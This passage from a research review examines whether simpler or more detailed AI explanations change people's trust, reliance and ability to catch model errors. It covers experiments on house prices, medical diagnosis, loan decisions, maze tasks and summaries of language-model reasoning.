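A small gap between a person's estimate and the model's can mean that the person moved toward the model or that the two agreed from the start. To tell these apart, the third experiment asked 1,000 people for an estimate before and after they saw the prediction, and calculated

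weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight they gave it is 0.5. This measure again did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden ones.

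In a pilot for this experiment, participants who could see the two-feature model's weights began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments. A simple model may therefore influence people's judgment because they learn its formula, even if they defer to it no more than to a complicated one.

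The main comparison changed both the number of features and the visibility of the weights at once. The researchers later ran an unplanned analysis of the version that displayed the most numbers, the eight-feature model with visible weights. In the first two experiments, participants strayed further from this model's predictions than from those of the other versions taken together. This is the best evidence in the project that a demanding presentation reduces reliance.

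But the content of that version may also have put people off. It gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which makes statistical sense alongside the other features but can look like a mistake. Participants could also see six facts that the two-feature model ignored, and may have thought it too crude. In either case, people would be reacting to what the model does rather than to the effort of reading about it.

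### Shorter explanations of the same system

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished two ways to simplify an explanation. A designer can describe less of the system, which makes the explanation less complete, or describe a cruder version of it, which makes the explanation less faithful. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes and then chose songs using 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper.

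The fullest version showed a sample of the actual trees, 15 similar listeners and a flowchart of the whole process. A second version kept the real trees but showed only five listeners and left out the flowchart. A third replaced the trees with a single approximate one and showed ten listeners. The last kept all the background material but reduced the reason for each song to a test on one feature.

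Participants rated how accurate and how complete they thought the explanations were, and the researchers added the two ratings to get a trust score. The score measures trust in the explanation rather than in the recommender. The three lowest scores all came from people who saw explanations that cited one feature, and most of those who saw the fullest explanations gave high scores. One person in the one-feature group could not understand why the explanation kept citing only loudness.

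Kulesza and colleagues report that the one-feature reasons were associated with greater mental demand, even though they had the fewest parts. Perhaps participants had to work to reconcile a crude reason with the song they were hearing. The real trees were difficult in another way, as people who saw them expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3 for the others. With only four or five people per version, the study can show that these effects are possible but can't reliably estimate how common they are.

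An explanation can also become shorter without becoming less accurate. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studied software agents that choose actions using programmed goals, beliefs and preferences. These agents don't use machine learning, so a program can list exactly which considerations led to an action. A full explanation answers "why did you do this?", while a contrastive explanation answers "why did you do this instead of that?" and leaves out anything that didn't affect the choice between the two.

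In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was not in her office and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop. The contrastive explanation of why the agent took its own card instead of someone else's has two parts: it had its own card, and it ranks using that card above borrowing one.

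Winikoff analyzed answers from 104 participants recruited online. They read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive explanations and a third got none. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant.

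People who got no explanation gave median ratings of 3.33 and 3.5, between those of the other two groups. Winikoff concludes that full explanations reduced trust, but the difference in trust between full explanations and none was not statistically significant. The evidence for harm comes from another question, about whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people who got a full explanation answered less positively than people who got none.

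The gain in trust from contrastive explanations did not depend on people liking them more. When all the participants compared the two kinds at the end, they favored the contrastive explanation in two situations, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. In one of the situations where they favored the full explanation, the contrastive one compared turning the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that people who had never considered tossing it may have found the comparison unhelpful.

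Winikoff expected contrastive explanations to take less effort because they are shorter, but did not measure effort. Contrastive explanations are also more relevant to the question, which could itself raise trust. A full explanation may lower confidence because it is tiring to read, or because it contains more reasons that the reader might disagree with. The analysis also excluded 27 people whose answers on two trust measures were inconsistent, so it leaves out the participants whose trust was hardest to measure.

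### Different formats for the same evidence

Changing only an explanation's format should give a cleaner test than removing content. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied only the format for 22 general practitioners, who diagnosed lung conditions such as early cancer and tuberculosis with a conversational AI's help. Each doctor completed 40 trials, in which the AI suggested a diagnosis and explained it as a decision tree, a table, a flowchart or text with the key evidence highlighted. After every five trials, the doctors rated their cognitive load on a standard questionnaire and their trust in the AI on a five-point scale.

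| Format | Cognitive load | Trust | Seconds per case | Doctors who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 4.05 | 93 | 5 |
| Table | 7.34 | 3.02 | 88 | 3 |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 4.17 | 92 | 8 |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 3.53 | 106 | 2 |

Across the four explanation formats, the correlation between the load and trust rankings is exactly zero. Doctors found the table format fairly easy but trusted the AI least with it, and they trusted the AI most with highlighted text, the second most demanding format. Harder explanations did not consistently bring more trust either, since the decision tree combined low load with high trust. Four averages are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and they don't show whether individual doctors trusted the AI more when they found its explanation easier.

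The researchers had predicted that highlighted text would get the lowest trust ratings. Doctors who preferred it said it was the format they knew best from other conversational AI, kept the full clinical context and suited the way they read. They also said its familiarity made it easier to understand, although the group as a whole rated it as demanding. Familiarity can apparently make a format feel comfortable even when it takes work to use.

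The AI's reliability affected trust more than the format of its explanations did. Chu and colleagues varied how often the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis, and average trust fell from 4.66 with the more reliable AI to 2.72 with the less reliable one. The gap between the most and least trusted formats was smaller, at 1.15 points. Format had no significant effect on the doctors' accuracy, which was at least 95 percent for all four formats. The study recorded accuracy and stated trust, but we can't tell from accuracy how much the doctors relied on the AI, because they could have reached the right diagnosis themselves.

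Even here, the formats differed in more than layout. They contained the same diagnostic evidence, but the highlighted text kept more of its context and the flowchart had more boxes and paths to follow. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a better-controlled comparison, in which people saw the same feature attributions as highlighting in a table, as a bar chart or as text. They often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly did not look at them in detail. People who skip an explanation are not affected by how hard it is to understand, which may be one reason experiments with online participants find so little effect of format.

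*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool. They saw either a summary or a detailed account, presented all at once or in steps. People who read the detailed account in steps reported about as much cognitive load as those who read a summary, and they wrote the best critiques of the system. Participants still preferred the summaries. The result is tentative because each version had only about eight readers, but it suggests that designers can make an explanation easier to read without removing content.

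### When the harder explanation works as well or better

Herm compared five kinds of explanation in an experiment with medical students, 246 of whom passed the quality checks. The students decided from chest X-rays whether each patient had COVID-19, with the help of a model that was right about 96 percent of the time. Each student judged one image with each kind of explanation and one with no explanation, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

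| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 s |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 s |
| Change that would alter the result (counterfactual) | 5 | 65% | 50 s |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 s |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 s |
| Which part of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 35 s |

Students did best with the explanations they found easiest. This is the strongest result in favor of low-effort explanations, but Herm measured neither trust nor reliance. Because the model was nearly always right, students could have scored well by understanding the image or by working out the model's answer and accepting it. Herm notes that fast answers may be a sign of overreliance. The explanations also gave different information, so some may have been more useful for reasons unrelated to effort.

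The counterfactual explanation was among the most demanding in Herm's experiment. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, also found that people had trouble with counterfactuals, but the effect on their decisions was more favorable. They recruited 288 people online to accept or reject loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw a model's prediction with its confidence and accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus an explanation, which was a SHAP bar chart, a rule, three similar applications or three counterfactuals.

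Participants practiced on eight cases with feedback, then decided eight more. The model was right on five of those eight. The researchers counted a decision as reliance if it agreed with the model. They also asked participants how difficult each decision was and, at the end, how easy the explanations were to understand. Participants rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than the SHAP chart.

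But with counterfactuals, people's agreement with the model depended more on whether it was correct. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions, with an estimated effect of 0.98 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They also report that counterfactuals made decisions easier when the model was correct, so an explanation that is hard to understand does not necessarily make each decision feel harder.

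Their accuracy results suggest a different interpretation of the effect on reliance. Counterfactuals seem to have worked mainly by reducing agreement with wrong predictions. When there are only two possible answers, agreeing with a correct prediction is the same as being accurate, so if counterfactuals had made people follow correct predictions more often, accuracy on those cases should have gone up. On the usual reading of such estimates, counterfactuals produced a gain of 0.87 when the model was wrong, and the change of −0.84 when the model was correct nearly cancels that gain. These effects come from follow-up analyses rather than tests of the original hypotheses, so they need repeating.

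Whatever the format of the explanation, participants found a decision easier when the model reported high confidence in its prediction, and their odds of agreeing with the prediction were about 3.4 times as high. Ease and reliance can therefore rise together without one causing the other. A researcher who only correlated effort with reliance could easily mistake the effect of the model's confidence for an effect of the explanation.

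*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's output in security tools. Counterfactuals produced the highest workload, but people's trust matched the system's correctness more closely with them than with a confidence score alone. Plain-language explanations led to the fastest decisions and raised perceived trust, but novices tended to trust them too much.

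*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, as they used an AI to diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound images. They all started with only the AI's diagnosis. The researchers then added probabilities, the location of the suspected tumor and finally areas of high and low confidence. Data from specialists would be especially useful here, but because the order never changed, the study can't separate the effect of detail from the effects of practice and fatigue.

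Mental demand did not change significantly as the detail increased, but stress was higher at the stage that introduced the tumor's location. Rezaeian and colleagues compared trust across levels of the AI's confidence rather than amounts of explanation. Clinicians trusted a suggestion slightly less when its highest probability was under 90 percent than when they saw no probability. They were responding to the AI's uncertainty rather than to the difficulty of the explanation.

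### Satisfaction, stated trust and reliance

Most of these experiments changed several things at once, and few measured reliance. The table sets out the main ones by task.

| Task | What changed together | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | Number of features, visibility of weights | Slightly higher for the simple model in one experiment, no clear difference in the next | No clear difference |
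| Music recommendations | Accuracy and amount of content | Lowest for one-feature reasons | Not measured |
| Robot and drone | Length and relevance | Higher for the shorter explanation | Not measured |
| Lung diagnosis | Layout, context and familiarity | Unrelated to cognitive load | Not measured |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Content and layout | Not measured | Not measured |
| Loan applications | Content, length and layout | Not measured | More selective with the format that people found hard |

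The most consistent benefit of easier explanations is that people find them more satisfying. People preferred summaries of training data to detailed accounts, and Narayanan and colleagues' participants found shorter sets of rules more satisfying. But the doctors' favorite format was one of the more demanding ones, and Winikoff's participants sometimes preferred the longer explanation.

Simplifying an explanation can raise stated trust by removing irrelevant parts, but it can also lower trust by making the explanation too crude to believe. Winikoff's contrastive explanations left out considerations irrelevant to the question, and participants reported more trust than with full explanations. In the music experiment, one-feature reasons replaced the recommender's actual reasoning with something cruder, and participants noticed. This account of the results is plausible but not established, because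 the two experiments involved different systems and one was very small.

The evidence for an effect on reliance is weaker. Neither of the experiments that measured reliance directly found that people generally followed a model more when its explanation was easier to understand. The apartment experiments are the better evidence because they were large and the researchers had committed to a prediction that turned out wrong. However, they tested one kind of model on members of the public and did not examine whether people would choose to adopt the simpler model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people might, because simple models are appealing.

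Researchers could isolate the effect of effort by changing only an explanation's wording, as in the earlier test of processing ease, or by presenting it in steps. They would then have to confirm that readers noticed the difference and record what those readers did. The participants would also need to resemble the people who will use the explanations. Doctors took part in two of these studies, but no study had working scientists judge a result in their own field.

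The effect of an explanation on trust may also depend on whether people expected the system's decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes research in which explanations had little effect on trust when the decision matched people's expectations. When it didn't, a moderate amount of detail raised trust, while a large amount could lower it.

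## When do longer or more detailed explanations win more trust?

In several experiments, people trusted a longer or more detailed explanation more than a shorter one. There are at least three possible reasons: readers may take detail as a sign of competence, the details may agree with what they already know, or the shorter explanation may leave out a factor or step they expected. A designer needs to know which reason applies, because detail that only signals competence could raise trust in wrong answers as much as in right ones.

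### Longer text from language models

Language models can write reasons why their answers are right, but these reasons may not describe how the model arrived at the answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the length of such reasons affects people's confidence in the answers.

In the experiment on length, 179 American adults recruited online each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The researchers had prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The briefest version,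 at about 9 words, gave the answer and the level of confidence without a reason.

Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not (a Bayes factor of 25). Participants were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reason, with a Bayes factor above 100.

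Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. For each participant, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a correct answer got a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reason at all, and the Bayes factor favored no difference by about 4 to 1. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were right that the explanations did not convey. Participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers matched the "sure" and "not sure" phrases to those probabilities.

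All of these ratings measure stated trust. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. That figure combines explanations of every length, so it can't show whether length affects reliance.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and took length as a cue to accuracy. Prior knowledge probably doesn't explain the effect, because participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects and rarely improved on the model's answers. Other displays of expertise may work the same way, since a meaningless equation can raise readers' opinion of a research abstract. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people trust shorter explanations more. But it didn't measure effort, and participants may have put little effort into the long explanations if they skimmed them,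 so it can't show that people trust explanations more when they are harder to understand.

### Which details raise trust

*Explainable agency* tested whether even useless details make an explanation more convincing, as they would if readers took any detail as a sign of competence. It added and removed particular kinds of information in explanations from a system that uses logical rules, rather than machine learning, to predict severe weather or detect illegal activity at sea.

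One explanation concerned a blizzard in Alaska. The shortest version listed forecasts of cold ground, high humidity, strong winds and heavy snow. A fuller version could add background facts and the rule that a blizzard is likely when these four conditions occur together. The fullest version was many times longer because it repeated each forecast as a separate conclusion and then combined them one at a time.

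The researchers analyzed answers from 111 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a shorter and a longer explanation side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for five of the comparisons, with the shorter version first.

| What the longer version added | Understanding | Completeness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting rules | 5.35 → 5.97 | 5.12 → 5.94 | 5.18 → 5.97 |
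| Background facts, with connecting rules in both versions | 6.00 → 6.23 | 5.80 → 6.09 | 5.83 → 5.94 |
| Background facts, with connecting rules in neither | 5.58 → 6.08 | 4.78 → 5.75 | 5.70 → 6.10 |
| Connecting rules and background facts | 5.34 → 6.44 | 4.90 → 6.39 | 5.27 → 6.22 |
| Repetition and trivial logical steps | 5.73 → 5.84 | 5.35 → 5.89 | 5.70 → 5.46 |

Connecting rules clearly raised all three ratings. Background facts raised them only when the connecting rules were missing, and their value depended on the example. Participants welcomed the humidity level in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma, but dismissed a reminder that 35 degrees is more than 24 as common sense. Repetition made explanations seem somewhat more complete but not more trustworthy, and 65 percent of participants said nothing extra in the longer version helped.

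Five people with a defense background gave similar answers about the maritime examples. They usually rated the fuller version higher, but they objected to repetition and obvious steps. One valued the connecting rule for illegal fishing because the technical definition of illegal fishing doesn't require any fish, which few readers would guess.

These results suggest that people want the steps that link the evidence to the conclusion. They don't support a general preference for length, although Steyvers and colleagues found one. The study designs may explain the difference, because it is easier to notice that an explanation merely repeats itself when comparing two side by side than when reading a single long one.

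Seeing both versions can also make people notice what the shorter one lacks. Winikoff's participants trusted the shorter explanations more, but they gave their ratings before seeing the other kind. His shorter explanations also kept everything relevant to the question, whereas the shorter version in *Explainable agency* often lacked the rule that made sense of the evidence. Neither study measured reliance.

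An explanation can also give more information without taking longer to read. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual in an experiment on Dutch house prices. A point counterfactual might state that the model would have predicted €50,000 less if the living area had been 95 square meters. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 90 to 100 square meters, so the reader learns that several values would have had the same effect.

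The researchers recruited 236 people online and randomly assigned them to see SHAP scores, one of these two kinds of explanation, or no explanation. Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation. For the next 20, they guessed both the price and the AI's prediction before seeing the answers. For the last 30, they saw only a description of each house and decided whether they or the AI should estimate its price. Better estimates improved their chances of winning a gift card.

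Only the group with interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation. These choices measure reliance, which most of the other studies of detail did not measure. But the difference disappeared for the half of the houses where the researchers hid three of the ten features. For those houses, every group left most of the estimates to the AI.

The result is weaker evidence that intervals are better than points, because one kind of explanation can differ significantly from no explanation while another does not, even if the two kinds don't differ significantly from each other. Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation in how well people estimated prices. Intervals did not help people predict the AI's output for new houses either. Participants took about 25 minutes to finish the experiment with either kind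 of counterfactual, so there is little sign that the extra information slowed them down.

### Longer rules

Software that learns rules from data usually favors short ones, partly because they tend to predict new cases better. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim question whether people also find short rules more convincing. Their example is a rule that identifies elephants by their trunks. The rule works, but adding great size, gray skin, tusks and big ears gives a much better picture of an elephant.

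They tested the idea with 158 pairs of learned rules about mushrooms, traffic deaths, the quality of life in cities and film ratings. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, usually with similar accuracy. One short rule, for example, classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise. The longer rule in that pair required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. People recruited online made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible.

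The researchers measured the relationship between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, so people tended to find longer rules more plausible there. It was close to zero for traffic deaths (0.05) and films (−0.01). People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

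Part of the preference came from misreading the word "and". A rule about cities that are "European capitals and World Heritage Sites" applies only to cities that are both. But "and" can also join two groups, as in "she invited friends and colleagues", and a reader who takes it this way will think each added condition makes the rule cover more cities. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the mushroom and city tests with new participants who had to correctly answer questions about the meaning of "and". The correlation for cities disappeared (−0.03), while the one for mushrooms fell only to 0.28.

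The mushroom result therefore needs another explanation. Perhaps people see four matching traits as better evidence than one. The result is also less general than one might expect from the 250 original judgments, because they covered only ten pairs of rules. The analysis treated these judgments as independent, although many participants gave several.

In a third test, which used only the film rules, participants also saw how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. They favored rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions (τ = 0.24), but the number of films covered had no clear effect on their choices. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52 percent of 995 films and the longer one for 53 percent of 55 films. The one-point difference is negligible, and the figure based on 995 films is far more reliable. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more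 closely, so showing these statistics could make longer rules more convincing than they should be.

### What medical experts accept

Fürnkranz and colleagues deliberately chose topics that their participants could understand but had no expert knowledge of. In much smaller studies two decades earlier, medical researchers had asked specialists about machine-learned rules.

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained software to recognize early dementia from patients' answers on two standard tests. The software produced short lists of rules, some of which treated a wrong answer as a good sign. One list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. The researchers then added constraints so that, for example, mistakes could count only as evidence of impairment.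 Accuracy was 90.7 percent with the constraints and 90.6 percent without them.

Two neurologists rated 32 of these lists, 16 from each version of the software. They scored each list from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow it when screening patients. The constraints raised the average rating from 3.25 to 5.56 for one neurologist and from 0.25 to 2.38 for the other. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its purpose, but the second had no connection with it.

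Pazzani and colleagues also checked whether the neurologists' willingness ratings correlated with the length of the lists. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with the total number of conditions was only 0.21 for the first neurologist and 0.02 for the second. The correlations with the number of conditions that conflicted with medical knowledge were higher, at 0.43 and 0.62. The neurologists apparently cared more about whether a list made medical sense than about how long it was. But the software had shortened all the lists, typically to four or five conditions, so the study did not test how they would react to a long one.

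A follow-up by the same group, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second medical problem and again found that experts were more willing to use rules that agreed with medical knowledge. Both studies measured stated willingness to use the rules. This is closer to actual use than a satisfaction rating is, but it doesn't show that anyone would follow the rules in a clinic.

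Other physicians objected that explanations were too short. Software prunes decision trees to make them work better on new patients, and a pruned tree may use only a few facts about a patient to reach a diagnosis. Kononenko (2001), in *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, reports that physicians often felt these trees described the diagnoses poorly and were "not sufficiently informative".

They preferred explanations from a Bayesian classifier, a model that adds up the evidence from all the available facts about a patient. Each fact gets a score in bits:

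score = log₂ (probability of the outcome given this fact / probability of the outcome before considering any facts)

A score of 1 bit doubles the probability of the outcome, and a score of −1 bit halves it. In Kononenko's example, the model predicted that a patient with a broken hip would recover without complications. The explanation has 15 rows, two of which each combine a pair of facts. The patient's health before the injury adds 0.52 bits for the prediction, and the use of antibiotics adds 0.32 bits against it. The rows total 2.01 bits for the prediction and 1.03 against, so together they nearly double its probability.

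This table has a complexity of about 3.3 bits by the entropy score for feature attributions, compared with 1.36 for the mushroom attribution described earlier. Yet physicians judged such explanations very good and felt that the model worked much as they did, by weighing the evidence for and against a diagnosis. Kononenko doesn't report how many physicians said this or give any ratings, and he had helped to develop the method they preferred. But he thought that rules extracted from a neural network in another project, which averaged more than 30 conditions each, were too complicated to help an expert.

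### Competence, knowledge and missing factors

An experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), which Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, comes closest to separating these reasons. In it, 100 students compared decision trees and sets of rules of different sizes. They found larger models more comprehensible when the data concerned labor, which they were expected to know about, but smaller models more comprehensible when the data concerned contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. If detail had only signaled competence, the students should have found the larger models more comprehensible for both subjects.

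Prior knowledge therefore seems to matter, at least for models that people read as trees or rules. But it can't explain why participants who knew little about a subject had more confidence in a language model's longer answers. Perhaps they could skim the prose and still be impressed, whereas the students had to follow each branch of a tree to understand it. The students also rated comprehensibility rather than trust, and the two datasets may have differed in more than familiarity.

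Agreement with an expert's knowledge is harder to separate from the inclusion of expected factors. The neurologists' ratings show that agreement matters even when explanations are about equally long. But the physicians who disliked pruned trees may have done so because the trees left out facts they would have checked themselves, and they expected those facts because of what they knew. Researchers could test the two reasons separately by giving experts equally long explanations, some that omit an expected factor and others that include it but have it point in the wrong direction. A third version could add a factor the experts consider irrelevant, to test whether length alone also increases their trust.

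## Do easier explanations help people notice when a model is wrong?

In tests by Steyvers and colleagues, long answers from language models made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A short explanation could have the same effect if people find it reassuring, but it could also help them find mistakes faster.

Researchers have often attributed overreliance to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat it as a choice instead. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking an output against what they would gain by catching a mistake, often without being aware of it. In simplified form, a person checks when

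chance of a mistake × value of catching it > effort of checking

Suppose a model is wrong 20 percent of the time, catching a mistake is worth 10 points, and checking takes effort equivalent to 3 points. Checking gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, which is less than the effort it takes, so a sensible person accepts the output without checking. An explanation that reduces the effort to 1 point makes checking worthwhile. But if the explanation also reassures the person so much that they think the model is wrong only 5 percent of the time, their estimate of the average gain falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. They stop checking again, even though the model is still wrong 20 percent of the time.

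An explanation can also be easy to read but reveal few mistakes. If it reveals only a quarter of them, checking gains 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 points, so it isn't worthwhile even if it takes only 1 point of effort. Ease can therefore improve or worsen people's judgment, depending on whether it helps them find mistakes or leads them to expect fewer.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. To keep trust from affecting the results, they did not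 reveal the AI's accuracy and gave no feedback after the practice rounds.

In the first experiment, 340 people saw the suggestion either alone or with its path highlighted on the maze. Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. If the estimates are on the log-odds scale, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, highlighting cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in the largest mazes by a factor of nearly six. The account explains the results for the smallest and largest mazes, because people can solve a small maze so quickly that an explanation saves them little work. The researchers had also predicted a benefit for the middle size but did not find one.

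The second experiment varied how much effort an explanation took to use but kept its content the same, which few studies of AI explanations have done. Another 170 people got written directions ("left, left, up, right, down") for the same kind of path that earlier participants had seen highlighted, and the researchers compared the two groups. On medium and large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with highlighted paths. People who got written directions relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who got no explanation. The researchers recruited the written-directions group later instead of assigning people to the two formats at random, but they used the same recruitment criteria and procedure.

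A small follow-up tested whether overreliance would disappear if mistakes were obvious. Fifteen people saw paths that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. This suggests that people reject an answer when they can see that it is wrong. The design isn't practical, though, because software that can detect an illegal step could usually avoid it.

The last two experiments examined the value of checking. When 114 people could earn 50 cents for each correct maze, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than when they could earn 1 cent. Another 76 people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer based on their choices to find the amount that made the two options equally attractive. Participants gave up about 19 more credits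 for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These experiments measured reliance directly and are strong evidence that people catch more mistakes when checking takes less effort, at least when the explanation contains everything they need. But the participants were members of the public solving puzzles for small payments, and the experiments did not test what happens when an explanation changes how often people expect the AI to be wrong.

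### Easy to read and easy to check

A highlighted path through a maze lets anyone confirm the answer by following it, but most explanations of machine-learning results don't let readers check whether the model is right. For example, a SHAP chart may show at a glance that a model classified a mushroom as edible because of its odor, but the reader still doesn't know whether the mushroom is edible. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their findings.

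Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. They reviewed 29 tests of explanations to see whether people working with an AI did better than either did alone. In the five tests where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the combination did better. In the other 24, the combination either did no better or did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves, after the results were available.

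In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) asked people to act as recruiters and judge 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria. An AI gave correct advice on 75 percent of the résumés. In two experiments, with 328 and 143 students, some participants also saw a simpler form of explanation, a heatmap that colored words by how much they affected the AI's advice. The heatmaps did not help participants recognize wrong advice, even without a time limit, and some people found them overwhelming. One possible reason is that an explanation can be easy to read without making the advice easier to check.

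The researchers then tested a simpler explanation with 320 students. It showed a bar for each criterion, green if the AI judged that the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. The researchers expected contradictions to stand out, such as a row of green bars for an applicant whom the AI called unsuitable. But participants made the right decision 74.3 percent of the time with the bars and 72.6 percent without them, not a significant difference. The bars made people more confident in their own decisions when the AI's advice was wrong, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but not when it was right.

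The bars made it easy to see what the AI had concluded about each criterion, but participants still had to read the résumé to find out whether the AI had misread it. Inexperience is probably not the only reason people follow wrong advice. In an earlier experiment without explanations, 162 human-resources employees made the right decision only 56 percent of the time when the advice they received was wrong, about the same as students at 58 percent.

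*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two ways of helping people check an AI's answers against documents. Some people saw relevant passages from the documents, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both made checking faster, and participants rated the workload favorably with both. But the passages lowered reliance on the AI, while the explanations raised reliance and trust, and people who saw them were worse at detecting errors. A likely reason is that the passages gave people evidence to compare with the answer, while the explanations made the answer more persuasive.

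Explanations can make people more likely to follow an AI's correct advice without making them more likely to override its wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode 40.0 percent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, too small a difference to count as a change.

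### Summaries of a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers often show users only a summary. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati compared summaries with other kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026). They recruited 125 high school graduates online and divided them into five groups of 25. Each person judged a model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose problems that participants would understand but mostly couldn't solve, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment.

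False trust here means the share of the answers a participant judged correct that were actually wrong. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table gives the results for problems they thought they might solve with more time.

| What people saw | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.0% | 47.4% |
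| Summary of the reasoning | 44.9% | 51.8% |
| Full reasoning | 41.3% | 61.7% |
| Argument for the answer | 37.3% | 61.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 35.7% | 64.0% |

People in this position did worse with the summary than with the other three explanations, though they did even worse with no explanation. When people already knew the solution, the summary produced the lowest false trust, at 21.4 percent. This fits the idea that a short explanation works for readers who can fill in the missing steps but leaves others with little to check. On problems that people couldn't solve at all, the one-sided argument was the worst explanation, with false trust of 53.6 percent.

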